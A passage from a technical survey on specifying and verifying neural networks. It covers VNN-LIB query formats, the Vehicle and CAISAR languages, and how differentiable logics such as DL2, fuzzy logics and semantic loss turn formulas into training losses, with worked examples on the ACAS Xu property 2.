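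This formula is weaker than it looks. If each footwear class has a probability of 0.2 and coat has 0.4, footwear wins by 0.6 to 0.4, but the network still predicts a coat. To rule that out, the specification has to compare individual classes:

∀x. ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ for every clothing class k, some footwear class j has f(x)_j > f(x)_k

Written out, the output condition is a conjunction of six disjunctions with three comparisons each. Flinkow and colleagues mention a similar constraint from DL2, an early method for turning formulas into losses. It applies to the combined probability of the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman in the image dataset CIFAR-100, and is meant to make a network more likely to mistake a man for a boy than for a bicycle.

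Output conditions can also exclude answers that are physically impossible. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a single die and returns, for each face i, a probability pᵢ that the face is visible. On a standard die, opposite faces add up to seven, and a camera cannot see two opposite faces at once. If a probability of 0.5 or more counts as "visible", the requirement is

∀x. P(x) ⇒ (p₁ < 0.5 ∨ p₆ < 0.5) ∧ (p₂ < 0.5 ∨ p₅ < 0.5) ∧ (p₃ < 0.5 ∨ p₄ < 0.5)

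Of the 64 possible combinations of visible and hidden faces, 27 satisfy this condition. One of them has no visible faces, and a further clause can exclude it. The other 26 are the possible views of a die. Six show one face, twelve show two faces that share an edge, and eight show three faces that meet at a corner. The formula still does not require the answer to match the photograph, so a network that reports only face 1 for every image satisfies it.

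### Statements about two inputs

Many requirements compare the network's behaviour on one input with its behaviour on another. Monotonicity is a simple case. Consider a network that estimates how many records a database query will return. Loosening the query can only add records, so the estimate should not fall. If coordinate i measures how loose the query is, the formula is

∀x, x′. (xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ∧ xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i) ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

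Global robustness extends standard robustness from the neighbourhood of a data point to every pair of nearby inputs:

∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x)_k − f(x′)_k| ≤ δ for every output k

A common form of individual fairness requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex, leave a decision unchanged. If s is the coordinate holding that attribute and a score of 0.5 or more means approval, this gives

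∀x, x′. (xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ s) ⇒ (f(x) ≥ 0.5 ∧ f(x′) ≥ 0.5) ∨ (f(x) < 0.5 ∧ f(x′) < 0.5)

A network that never receives the attribute satisfies this formula automatically, even if it disadvantages the same people through their postcode or occupation.

In formal verification, a hyperproperty usually means a statement that compares several runs of the same program. Cordeiro and colleagues' definition, a guarantee for any input, is looser and could also cover some properties of a single run. Their examples all compare two outputs, however. One of them, confidence-based robustness, avoids the conflict at class boundaries by tolerating a change of class near them. With conf for the network's confidence and κ for a threshold, it can take the form

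∀x, x′. (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ conf(f(x)) ≥ κ) ⇒ f assigns x and x′ the same class

Here the network appears in the input condition. Moving the confidence requirement into the output condition restores the usual form without changing the meaning. The output condition then becomes "conf(f(x)) < κ, or both inputs have the same class".

Statements about two inputs also fit the general form if two copies of the network are treated as a single network that maps the pair (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). Katz and colleagues describe this method for global robustness. It doubles the number of ReLUs, from 300 to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, and the search is no longer confined to a small region. They proved global robustness only for small networks.

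The pairs also form a region that constant bounds on x and x′ can't describe. For a network with one input, the pairs with |x − x′| ≤ 0.1 form a diagonal strip in the plane, not a box. Writing x′ = x + d fixes this, because x and d can each have constant bounds, with d between −0.1 and 0.1. The combined network then has to compute f(x) and f(x + d).

### VNN-LIB and the verification competition

Most verifiers read specifications in a common language called VNN-LIB, while a separate file in the ONNX format holds the network. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so the author has to negate the specification before writing it down. If property 2's network took its inputs in feet, radians and feet per second, the core of the query in version 1.0 would be:

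```
(assert (>= X0 55947.691))
(assert (>= X3 1145.0))
(assert (<= X4 60.0))
(assert (<= Y1 Y0))
(assert (<= Y2 Y0))
(assert (<= Y3 Y0))
(assert (<= Y4 Y0))
```

X0 to X4 are the inputs in the order of the table above, and Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict". Each comparison starts with its operator, so the fourth line means Y1 ≤ Y0. The assertions must all hold together, so the negated disjunction of four comparisons appears as four separate lines, each with the opposite inequality. If the verifier finds that no input satisfies all the assertions, property 2 is true.

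Cordeiro and colleagues identify four weaknesses in this version. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised standard that removes some of them.

| Weakness | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | one network per query, no access to hidden neurons, only searches for counterexamples | several networks, access to hidden neurons, still only searches for counterexamples |
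| Conciseness | a separate variable for every number, no reusable definitions | arrays with indices, but bounds still apply to one element at a time and there are no reusable definitions |
| Rigour | no formal syntax or semantics | formal grammar, types and semantics, checked in the proof assistant Agda |
| Datasets | no way to refer to a dataset | unchanged |

VNN-LIB specifications can be very long. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with 792 inputs in which a one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines, including 1,584 assertions for lower and upper bounds. Roy and colleagues concentrate on problems with syntax, expressivity, types and semantics, and don't list conciseness or datasets, so version 2.0 unsurprisingly does little about those two. Languages built on top of VNN-LIB can handle them.

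The biggest gain in expressivity is for statements about two inputs. This query, shown without the line that gives the version number, searches for a violation of monotonicity in a network with one input and one output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
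(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The phrase "equal-to" means that f and g are the same network, so a violation is a pair of inputs in increasing order whose outputs decrease. A verifier can then reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other. Previously, users had to merge the copies into one large ONNX file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Another declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

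Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, although networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Someone who chooses the type "real" in a query explicitly permits this and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

Verifiers have adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly, but few benchmarks depend on its new features so far. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks in that year's competition. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by vibecheck, which was built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. All 24 benchmarks in the main track were available in both versions of VNN-LIB. Four of the six in the extended track used only version 2.0, including one on monotonicity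 and one on isomorphic networks, both for ACAS Xu. These four contributed 200 of the 3,618 verification problems. The tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers hope to drop version 1.0 next year.

The 2026 competition also began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the specified bounds exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and the rules could count both answers as correct. A counterexample whose output misses its condition by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof.

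### Vehicle and CAISAR

A higher-level language can generate these queries from something closer to the original formula. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, show how their language does this for the car in a cross-wind from the background section. The controller receives the current and previous position readings, x and y, in metres from the centre of the road. The version below shortens their specification, renames its parts and corrects what appear to be slips in the published listing. It starts by declaring the network:

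```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]
```

This declares a function from arrays of two rational numbers to arrays of one rational number. The specification contains no weights. The user supplies a network when compiling the specification, so the same text can serve several networks.

```
scale : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [2]
scale r = foreach i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0
```

The network was designed for inputs between 0 and 1, but the readings are in metres and range from −4 to 4, so the function "scale" converts them. The expression "r ! i" picks element i of the array r, counting from zero, and "foreach" builds a new array from the results.

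```
inRange : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
inRange r = forall i . -3.25 <= r ! i <= 3.25

steady : Tensor Rat [2] -> Bool
steady r =
  -1.25 < controller (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * r ! 0 - r ! 1 < 1.25
```

These are the input condition P and the output condition Q. "Bool" means each returns true or false. Element 0 of r is the current reading and element 1 is the previous one. The network receives the scaled readings, but the rest of the condition is in metres.

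```
@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => steady r
```

The final lines state the specification in the general form, and "@property" marks it as something to check. From the same text, Vehicle can produce queries for the verifier, a loss for training, and a statement that Agda can use in a larger proof. Another keyword, "@dataset", refers to a file of examples, so a user can require robustness around every image in a collection without copying pixels into the specification. Vehicle also checks array sizes before it runs a verifier, so trying to read the third element of a two-element array causes an immediate error.

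CAISAR is a verification platform whose language extends WhyML, an existing language for program verification. It also supports reusable definitions, datasets and several networks. Cordeiro and colleagues, some of whom develop Vehicle, consider CAISAR's definitions harder to combine and note that it does not track array sizes in its types. CAISAR connects to many more verifiers than Vehicle and, unlike Vehicle, lets several work together, but it lacks Vehicle's support for training.

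### The embedding gap

A verifier checks inequalities between a network's inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues use three steps to connect these inequalities to what people care about, which is whether the car stays on the road.

1. If a controller meets the requirement in metres, the car stays on the road.
2. If a network meets a corresponding requirement on scaled numbers, then the network together with the scaling function meets the requirement in metres.
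3. The trained network meets the requirement on scaled numbers.

The first step explains where the constant 1.25 comes from. The road is 6 metres wide, the sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. Let p₀ and p₁ be the car's last two positions, s₀ and s₁ the readings at those positions, and c the controller's correction to the velocity. If the controller did nothing and the wind stayed constant, the car would repeat its last movement and reach 2p₁ − p₀. With the correction c and a change in wind w, it reaches

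p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + w

Each reading is the position plus an error, s = p + e. Replacing the positions on the right with readings gives

p₂ = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + w

The specification keeps the absolute value of the expression in brackets below 1.25. The sensor errors add at most 0.5 + 0.25 and the wind at most 1, so the total is less than 3 and the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the input condition holds again and the same argument applies to the next step. Daggitt and colleagues write this kind of proof by induction in Agda.

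For the third step, the verifier needs a formula about the numbers the network actually receives. If a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8 are the scaled readings, then 2x − y = 16a − 8b − 4, and the specification becomes

∀a, b. (0.09375 ≤ a ≤ 0.90625 ∧ 0.09375 ≤ b ≤ 0.90625) ⇒ |g(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

where g is the network without the scaling function. An expert on cars could check the original formula but would have difficulty recognising this one. It would also change if the developers chose a different scale, even though the requirement on the car would stay the same.

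Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for the second step. Automated network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversions or discrete quantities such as switches. Proof assistants can, but users would have to write the scaled formula by hand, possibly with tens of thousands of inputs. Vehicle derives the scaled formula automatically.

This works well when the conversion is a short formula. It is much harder for a camera, because the conversion from the world to the network's inputs includes everything that determines the image. In one competition benchmark, MetaRoom, a robot must recognise objects when its camera moves by a tiny amount, such as 0.00001 metres. The benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional map to calculate the images along the movement, then takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges form a box that contains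 all those images, so a proof for the box covers the movement, as far as the map is accurate. But the box lets every pixel vary independently, even though the camera moves in only one direction. It therefore also contains many images that the camera could never produce, and a counterexample may be one of them.

Another benchmark tests an MNIST classifier on slanted digits by putting a generative network in front of it. The generator takes an image and a few numbers that control the slant, and the specification places a ball around those numbers instead of around the pixels. This covers changes that no small pixel ball could contain, but the proof applies only to the slanted digits the generator produces, which may differ from those that people write.

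Most tasks also lack an exact definition of the inputs a network will encounter in use. A specification in Vehicle or CAISAR can refer to a dataset instead, but the user must still decide how far the requirement extends around each example.

### How arbitrary the properties are

Flinkow and colleagues describe their framework as a way to train networks for arbitrary properties in a subset of first-order logic. In this subset, the input condition may combine only constant bounds on individual inputs, and the network may appear only in the output condition. One of the original properties for their drone controller did not fit, because it applied when the drone's height exceeded a limit that depended on its horizontal position. They replaced that position with a fixed value from a data point.

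Verifiers accept a wider class of formulas, but even version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has only comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Users can get around this by building part of the specification into the network. In a competition benchmark on electrical grids, a network predicts how power should flow, and the requirement involves sines and cosines. The proposers added a second component that calculates how far each physical constraint is violated, so the specification only has to bound that component's output. This makes the formula simple, but much of the requirement is then in the network file, so anyone checking the specification has to check that file too.

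Requirements that mix "for all" and "there exists" are harder to accommodate. Suppose a bank wants every rejected applicant to have some way of being accepted by making modest changes:

∀x. rejected(f(x)) ⇒ ∃x′. (x′ is a modest change to x ∧ accepted(f(x′)))

A counterexample is a rejected applicant for whom every modest change also leads to rejection. A verifier must check all the changes to recognise one, but a VNN-LIB query only specifies a search for a set of values that satisfies its assertions. Vehicle's language includes both "for all" and "there exists", but its compiler cannot translate every specification for every tool.

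Requirements about frequencies need a probability distribution as well. The fairness formula above compares two versions of the same applicant, but a requirement that two groups have equal approval rates depends on how common each kind of applicant is, and no formula over individual inputs and outputs contains that information. The same applies to a requirement that a classifier be wrong on at most 1% of the images it receives. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that verification would benefit from a probabilistic specification language, but list it as future work.

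## Translating a formula into a loss

Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the loss, but a formula that is only true or false does not change gradually. Vehicle's tutorial uses the specification f(0) > 2 as an example. Suppose f(x) = wx + b with b = 1.2, so that f(0) = 1.2 and the specification is false. If the loss is 0 for "true" and 1 for "false", raising b to 1.3 brings f(0) closer to 2 but leaves the loss at 1. The derivative is zero everywhere except at b = 2, where the loss jumps and has no derivative. Gradient descent would therefore leave the network unchanged.

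The remedy is to measure how far the network is from meeting the specification. The loss 2 − f(0) is positive when f(0) is too small and negative when the specification holds. At b = 1.2 the loss is 0.8 and its derivative with respect to b is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step raises b by 0.1, and the specification becomes true at the ninth step. (The tutorial prints the loss as f(0) − 2, which has the wrong sign under its own convention that values below 0 mean "true". Minimising that expression would push the output down, away from the goal.)

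To train with gradients, we need to translate the formula into a loss that has a usable gradient. XSAT, a solver for formulas about floating-point numbers, also minimises a numerical loss, but Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) point out in *DL2* that its loss for a comparison depends on how the computer stores the two numbers and is not differentiable anywhere.

A differentiable logic has a translation rule for each kind of comparison and each connective, so it can translate a long formula piece by piece. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) lists the choices the designer of such a logic has to make: the range of values, which connectives to include, and how to translate connectives and comparisons.

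### DL2

DL2 stands for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic". Its values run from 0 upwards. Exactly 0 means "true", and a positive value measures the violation. The main rules, with L for the loss, are:

L(t ≤ t′) = max(t − t′, 0)

L(A ∧ B) = L(A) + L(B)

L(A ∨ B) = L(A) · L(B)

Here t and t′ can be any expressions that are differentiable almost everywhere, such as a constant, one output of the network or a sum of several outputs. Equality means that both t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t hold, so its loss is |t − t′|. Fischer and colleagues mention a network that generates images of galaxies and must preserve the total brightness. The loss is the absolute difference between the sum of the input pixels and the sum of the output pixels.

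Adding works for "and" because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. Multiplying works for "or" because a product is 0 if any factor is 0. Fischer and colleagues prove that under these rules the loss is 0 exactly when the formula holds. If the two rules were swapped, a conjunction would count as true whenever one of its parts was true.

DL2's constraint on the combined probability p of the CIFAR-100 classes for people shows how the product behaves. It requires p to be either very small or very large. With a tolerance of 0.05, this is

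p ≤ 0.05 ∨ p ≥ 0.95

At p = 0.4, the two comparisons have losses of 0.35 and 0.55, so the disjunction has a loss of 0.1925. Between the two limits, the loss is (p − 0.05)(0.95 − p). Its derivative, 1 − 2p, is 0.2 at p = 0.4, so gradient descent lowers p towards the nearer limit. At p = 0.5, the loss peaks, so the derivative is zero even though the constraint is violated.

### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics, which predate their use in machine learning, assign every statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1, where 1 means "true". To use a truth value a as a loss, one can minimise 1 − a. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2022) analysed several fuzzy logics for this purpose, and *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for the four below. The last two columns apply these rules to truth values of 0.8 and 0.5, with p = 2 for Yager.

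| Logic | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | "And" of 0.8 and 0.5 | "Or" of 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Yager | max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) | min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1) | 0.46 | 0.94 |

All four logics agree with ordinary logic when a and b are each 0 or 1, and differ only for values in between. Yager's logic has a hardness parameter p of at least 1. It coincides with Łukasiewicz's at p = 1 and approaches Gödel's as p grows.

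These logics differ more in their gradients than in their values. In Gödel's logic, the "and" of 0.8 and 0.5 is the smaller value, 0.5, so training would ignore the 0.8. In product logic, the derivative with respect to each value is the other value, so the weaker statement gets the larger gradient (0.8, compared with 0.5 for the stronger). Łukasiewicz's "and" has zero gradient when the two values sum to less than 1. Fischer and colleagues give an example from probabilistic soft logic, which uses this rule. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1, x₀ and x₁, should both equal 1 but start at 0.2. The truth value is max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and it remains 0 after any small change. DL2's loss is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1| = 1.6, and gradient descent raises both numbers. Fischer and colleagues also cite Evans and Grefenstette, who compared fuzzy rules and found multiplication the best suited to gradient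 descent.

Fuzzy logic has no standard way to turn a comparison between two real numbers into a degree of truth. Ślusarz and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which compresses every positive number into the range from 0 to 1. The natural form of their rule is

value of (t ≤ t′) = 1 − max(tanh(t − t′), 0)

This gives the false statement 5 ≤ 3 a truth value of about 0.04. (A worked example in the same paper uses 0.75, which does not follow from the tanh rule.) Compression weakens the gradient for large violations. The magnitude of the derivative is 0.99 when t exceeds t′ by 0.1, 0.07 when the excess is 2, and less than 0.0002 when it is 5. The derivative of DL2's comparison, by contrast, is 1 however large the violation is.

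### The measure from signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a robot's speed. Engineers measure how strongly a signal meets such a requirement with a signed number called "robustness", which is unrelated to perturbation balls. In 2020, Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed a smoother version of this measure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Only their treatment of comparisons and connectives is relevant here.

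The value of t ≤ t′ is the difference t′ − t. It can be any real number, and values above 0 mean "true". *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) applies this rule to standard robustness, which gives

δ − ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖

If δ = 0.1 and the output changes by 0.13, the value is −0.03. If the output changes by 0.04, the value is 0.06. DL2's losses would be 0.03 and 0, so DL2 discards the margin by which the network meets the limit.

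The simplest "and" on this scale is the minimum, but it responds to only one part of the formula. Varnai and Dimarogonas replaced it with a weighted combination. Let m be the smallest of the values a₁, …, a_M, and let rᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m be the relative distance of aᵢ from it. The value of the conjunction is

- if m > 0: Σ aᵢ e^(−νrᵢ) / Σ e^(−νrᵢ)
- if m < 0: Σ m e^(rᵢ) e^(νrᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ)
- if m = 0: 0

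The positive constant ν acts as the hardness, since the result approaches the minimum as ν grows. If every part is true, the value is an average in which the smallest aᵢ has the most weight. If any part is false, m is negative and every rᵢ is zero or negative, so each term being averaged lies between m and 0 and the result is negative. For example, if ν = 1 and both parts have the value −0.2, the conjunction is also −0.2. Improving one part to −0.1 raises the conjunction to −0.17, whereas the minimum would stay at −0.2. In the 2022 paper by Slusarz and colleagues, the formula for m > 0 has m instead of aᵢ, which would make the weights cancel and leave the plain minimum.

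Negating all the values, combining them with "and", and negating the result gives "or". *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) also uses signed values but approximates the minimum and maximum with a different smooth function.

### Property 2 under each translation

Under property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, "clear of conflict" (COC) must not have the highest score. Suppose that for some input in the specified region, a network returns these scores:

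| COC | WL | WR | SL | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

COC has the highest score, so all four comparisons in the disjunction are false. They fail by margins of 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. With non-strict comparisons, DL2 multiplies the margins:

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.00025

The other obvious choice is the smallest margin, 0.05, because raising the score for "weak right" by that amount would close the gap. This minimum corresponds to the maximum in Gödel's logic, because lower values here mean closer to true.

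The derivative of DL2's product with respect to one margin is the product of the other three. For "weak right", it is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005. The table gives the derivatives of three losses with respect to each margin. The last row uses the temporal-logic measure with its sign reversed, so lower is again better.

| | WL | WR | SL | SR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | |
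| DL2 | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Temporal-logic measure, ν = 1 | −0.055 | 1.586 | 0.105 | −0.033 | 0.071 |

If gradient descent could adjust the scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the minimum would lower COC to 0.20 and raise WR to 0.35, so property 2 would hold. One step on DL2's loss would reduce the smallest margin only from 0.05 to about 0.0485. DL2 gives all four alternatives a gradient, with the largest going to the one closest to being true, but all of these gradients are tiny.

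The tiny gradients come from multiplying numbers below 1. If the network's scores were ten times as large, the margins would be 2, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. DL2's loss would grow ten-thousandfold to 2.5, and its largest derivative would rise from 0.005 to 5. The minimum would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and its derivative would still be 1. The size of DL2's gradient for a long disjunction therefore depends heavily on the scale of the scores, although the formula means the same at any scale.

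The temporal-logic measure has a different problem, visible in its two negative derivatives. If the score for "weak left" falls so that its margin grows from 0.20 to 0.21, the comparison is further from true. Yet the loss drops from 0.0706 to 0.0700, because the margin's weight in the average shrinks faster than the margin grows. Gradient descent would therefore push "weak left" in the wrong direction while it corrects "weak right". At ν = 5, the loss is 0.0503, close to the minimum.

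With the tanh rule, the four comparisons have fuzzy truth values of 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.76. Gödel's logic takes the largest, so the loss is 0.05. Product logic gives a loss of 0.00024, almost the same as DL2's, because 1 − (a + b − ab) = (1 − a)(1 − b), so the product rule for "or" also multiplies the distances from truth. Łukasiewicz's logic adds the four truth values and caps the sum at 1, so the loss is 0 and there is no gradient, although every comparison is false. Yager's logic with p = 2 gives the same result.

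### Semantic loss

The translations so far all build the loss out of the parts of a formula. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, took another approach, which Vehicle's tutorial counts among the first attempts to turn logical specifications into losses. It applies to networks whose outputs are probabilities for yes-or-no labels. Imagine drawing each label at random, independently of the others, with the probability the network assigns to it. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the resulting labels satisfy the formula:

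L = −log Σ ( Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ) )

The sum runs over all combinations of labels that satisfy the formula. Within each combination, i runs over the labels that are "yes" and j over those that are "no". The loss ranges from 0 to infinity, and it is 0 only if combinations that violate the formula have zero probability.

For example, the die classifier must not report two opposite faces as visible at once. Suppose the network returns the following probabilities.

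| Opposite faces | Probabilities | Probability that at most one is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 |

The pairs have no faces in common, so the sum over the 27 permitted combinations is 0.82 × 0.92 × 0.58 = 0.44, and the loss is −log 0.44 = 0.83. Its derivative is 1.03 with respect to p₃ and 1.21 with respect to p₄. Gradient descent lowers both probabilities, the smaller one slightly faster.

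DL2 can handle this requirement if a face counts as visible when its probability is at least 0.5. Only the third pair then violates it, and with non-strict comparisons the loss is (0.7 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.02. If p₄ falls to 0.4, DL2's loss becomes 0 and training on it stops. The semantic loss is still 0.61, because impossible combinations have a probability of 46%. DL2's loss applies the requirement to the rounded labels, while the semantic loss reaches 0 only if the network gives impossible combinations zero probability.

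Semantic loss depends only on which combinations satisfy a formula, so two ways of writing the same condition always have the same loss. Its main limitation is that it only handles statements about labels. Property 2 compares the sizes of scores, which no list of permitted label combinations can express. Fischer and colleagues add that semantic loss cannot handle regression, where a network predicts quantities instead of classes, and that it becomes intractable for large constraints with many variables. The number of label combinations doubles with each additional label, and the shortcut for the die works only because its constraint splits into independent pairs.

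### Negation

How a translation handles "not" depends largely on its scale.

| Translation | Range | Value for "true" | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 to ∞ | 0 | rewrite the formula |
| Fuzzy logics | 0 to 1 | 1 | usually 1 − a |
| Temporal-logic measure | −∞ to ∞ | above 0 | −a |
| Semantic loss | 0 to ∞ | 0 | sum over the other combinations |

DL2 moves negation inwards until it reaches the comparisons, because it cannot compute the value of ¬A from the value of A. Every true statement has the value 0, whether it is barely true or true by a wide margin, so the value does not measure how far the statement's negation is from holding. DL2 replaces ¬(A ∧ B) with ¬A ∨ ¬B, and ¬(A ∨ B) with ¬A ∧ ¬B, and finally turns ¬(t ≤ t′) into t′ < t. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 also rewrites implication, replacing A ⇒ B with ¬A ∨ B.

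An attack searches for an input that makes the negated specification true, so the negation must be translated into a loss even when the specification does not contain "not". For property 2, the DL2 loss of the negation is the sum of max(y_k − y_COC, 0) over the other four actions k. The scores in the example above have a loss of 0, so the input is a counterexample. If the network returned 0.20 for COC and 0.10, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.05 for the other actions, the loss would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and an attack could change the input to reduce the loss.

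For fuzzy logics, both papers by Ślusarz and her co-authors define the negation of a truth value a as 1 − a, which has a usable gradient. Flinkow and colleagues list a different negation for the Gödel and product logics, which is 1 if a is 0 and 0 otherwise. If a is 0.3, its negation is then 0 instead of 0.7. This version brings back the original problem, because its derivative is zero wherever it exists. Two experiments that both use "Gödel logic" may therefore train with quite different losses if their formulas contain negations.

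### Strict inequality

The specification f(0) > 2 requires the output to exceed 2, not merely to reach it. DL2 treats t < t′ as "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′", with the rule

L(t ≠ t′) = ξ if t = t′, and 0 otherwise

where ξ is a positive constant. The loss for f(0) > 2 is therefore max(2 − f(0), 0), plus ξ if f(0) is exactly 2. This matches the formula, but the extra term is a jump at a single point and provides no gradient. In the opening example, b reaches 2 after eight steps. The loss is then ξ, so the specification is correctly recorded as false, but there is no slope to move b any further. The signed loss 2 − f(0) still has a derivative of −1 there, so the ninth step takes b past 2.

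Exact ties are rare when outputs vary continuously, and *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* reports that the choice of ξ has no significant influence. The property 2 example has no ties, so strict comparisons give the same loss of 0.00025. If "weak right" rose to exactly 0.30, the non-strict loss would be 0, while the strict loss would be 0.20 × ξ × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005ξ. Engineers who want a usable gradient at the boundary can require a small margin instead, such as f(0) ≥ 2.01.

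Signed measures give t < t′ and t ≤ t′ the same value, so they cannot distinguish the two when t = t′ and both values are 0. Slusarz and colleagues count only values above 0 as true, which makes t ≤ t′ false in that case. Flinkow and colleagues reverse the sign and count 0 as true, which makes t < t′ true there.

### Argmax and classification robustness

A classifier's prediction is the position of its highest score, written argmax. Like a truth value, it is constant except where it jumps, so it provides no usable gradient.

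This is why Casadio and colleagues trained for strong classification robustness instead of classification robustness. With a threshold η for the correct class c, its DL2 loss is max(η − f(x)_c, 0), a single comparison with a usable gradient. Fischer and colleagues had used a threshold in a training constraint as early as 2019. But the same paper also contains a way to avoid argmax without changing the requirement. In DL2's language for searching a network's inputs, the condition that the network predict class c stands for a conjunction of comparisons:

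f(x)_k < f(x)_c for every other class k

Requiring class c to have the highest score means requiring f(x)_c ≥ f(x)_k for every other class k. The loss for this conjunction is the sum of max(f(x)_k − f(x)_c, 0) over the other classes. Each term changes gradually with the scores, so the jump in a loss written with argmax comes from argmax, not from the requirement.

The two losses guide training differently. For example, a network might assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 to three classes, where the first class is correct and the threshold is 0.52. The threshold loss is 0.12, and its gradient raises only the first score. The conjunction's loss is 0.05, and its gradient changes only the first two scores, raising the first and lowering the second. The conjunction's loss falls to 0 once the correct class has any lead, while the threshold loss stays positive until that class's probability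 reaches 0.52.

Flinkow and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.7 to the raw scores of an MNIST network. This threshold would guarantee the correct class for probabilities, but it does not for raw scores. They describe it as an arbitrary bound on one score that does not prevent the label from changing. They also train with the conjunction of comparisons.

If the conjunction covers all classes, it includes a comparison of the correct class with itself, f(x)_c ≥ f(x)_c, which is always true with a margin of exactly 0. This adds nothing to the loss in DL2. In the temporal-logic measure, however, it makes the smallest value 0 whenever the correct class leads. The measure then returns 0 however large the lead is, since its formula would otherwise divide by zero. Flinkow and colleagues therefore do not use this form with the temporal-logic measure. Leaving out this comparison removes the guaranteed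 zero, but an exact tie with another class would still produce one.

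## When a loss respects the meaning of its formula

At an input that violates property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, the translations in the previous section gave losses of 0, 0.00025, 0.05 and 0.071. The translation that gave 0 uses a logic that reserves this value for "true", even though the formula is false at that input. To judge a translation, we need to know what its loss implies about the formula, and whether rewriting the formula in an equivalent form changes the loss.

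### Soundness, completeness and adequacy

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, call a translation sound if a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the formula, and complete if a network that satisfies the formula has a correspondingly low loss. A translation with both properties is adequate. (The background section used "sound" and "complete" for verifiers, where they describe what a tool can prove.) The definitions become precise once we fix a threshold τ for "low":

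- sound at τ: if the loss is at most τ, the formula is true
- complete at τ: if the formula is true, the loss is at most τ

Raising τ makes completeness easier to achieve and soundness harder. Łukasiewicz's logic is unsound at τ = 0, because it gave property 2 a loss of 0 although all four comparisons were false. Fischer and colleagues proved that DL2's loss is 0 exactly when the formula holds, so DL2 is sound and complete at τ = 0.

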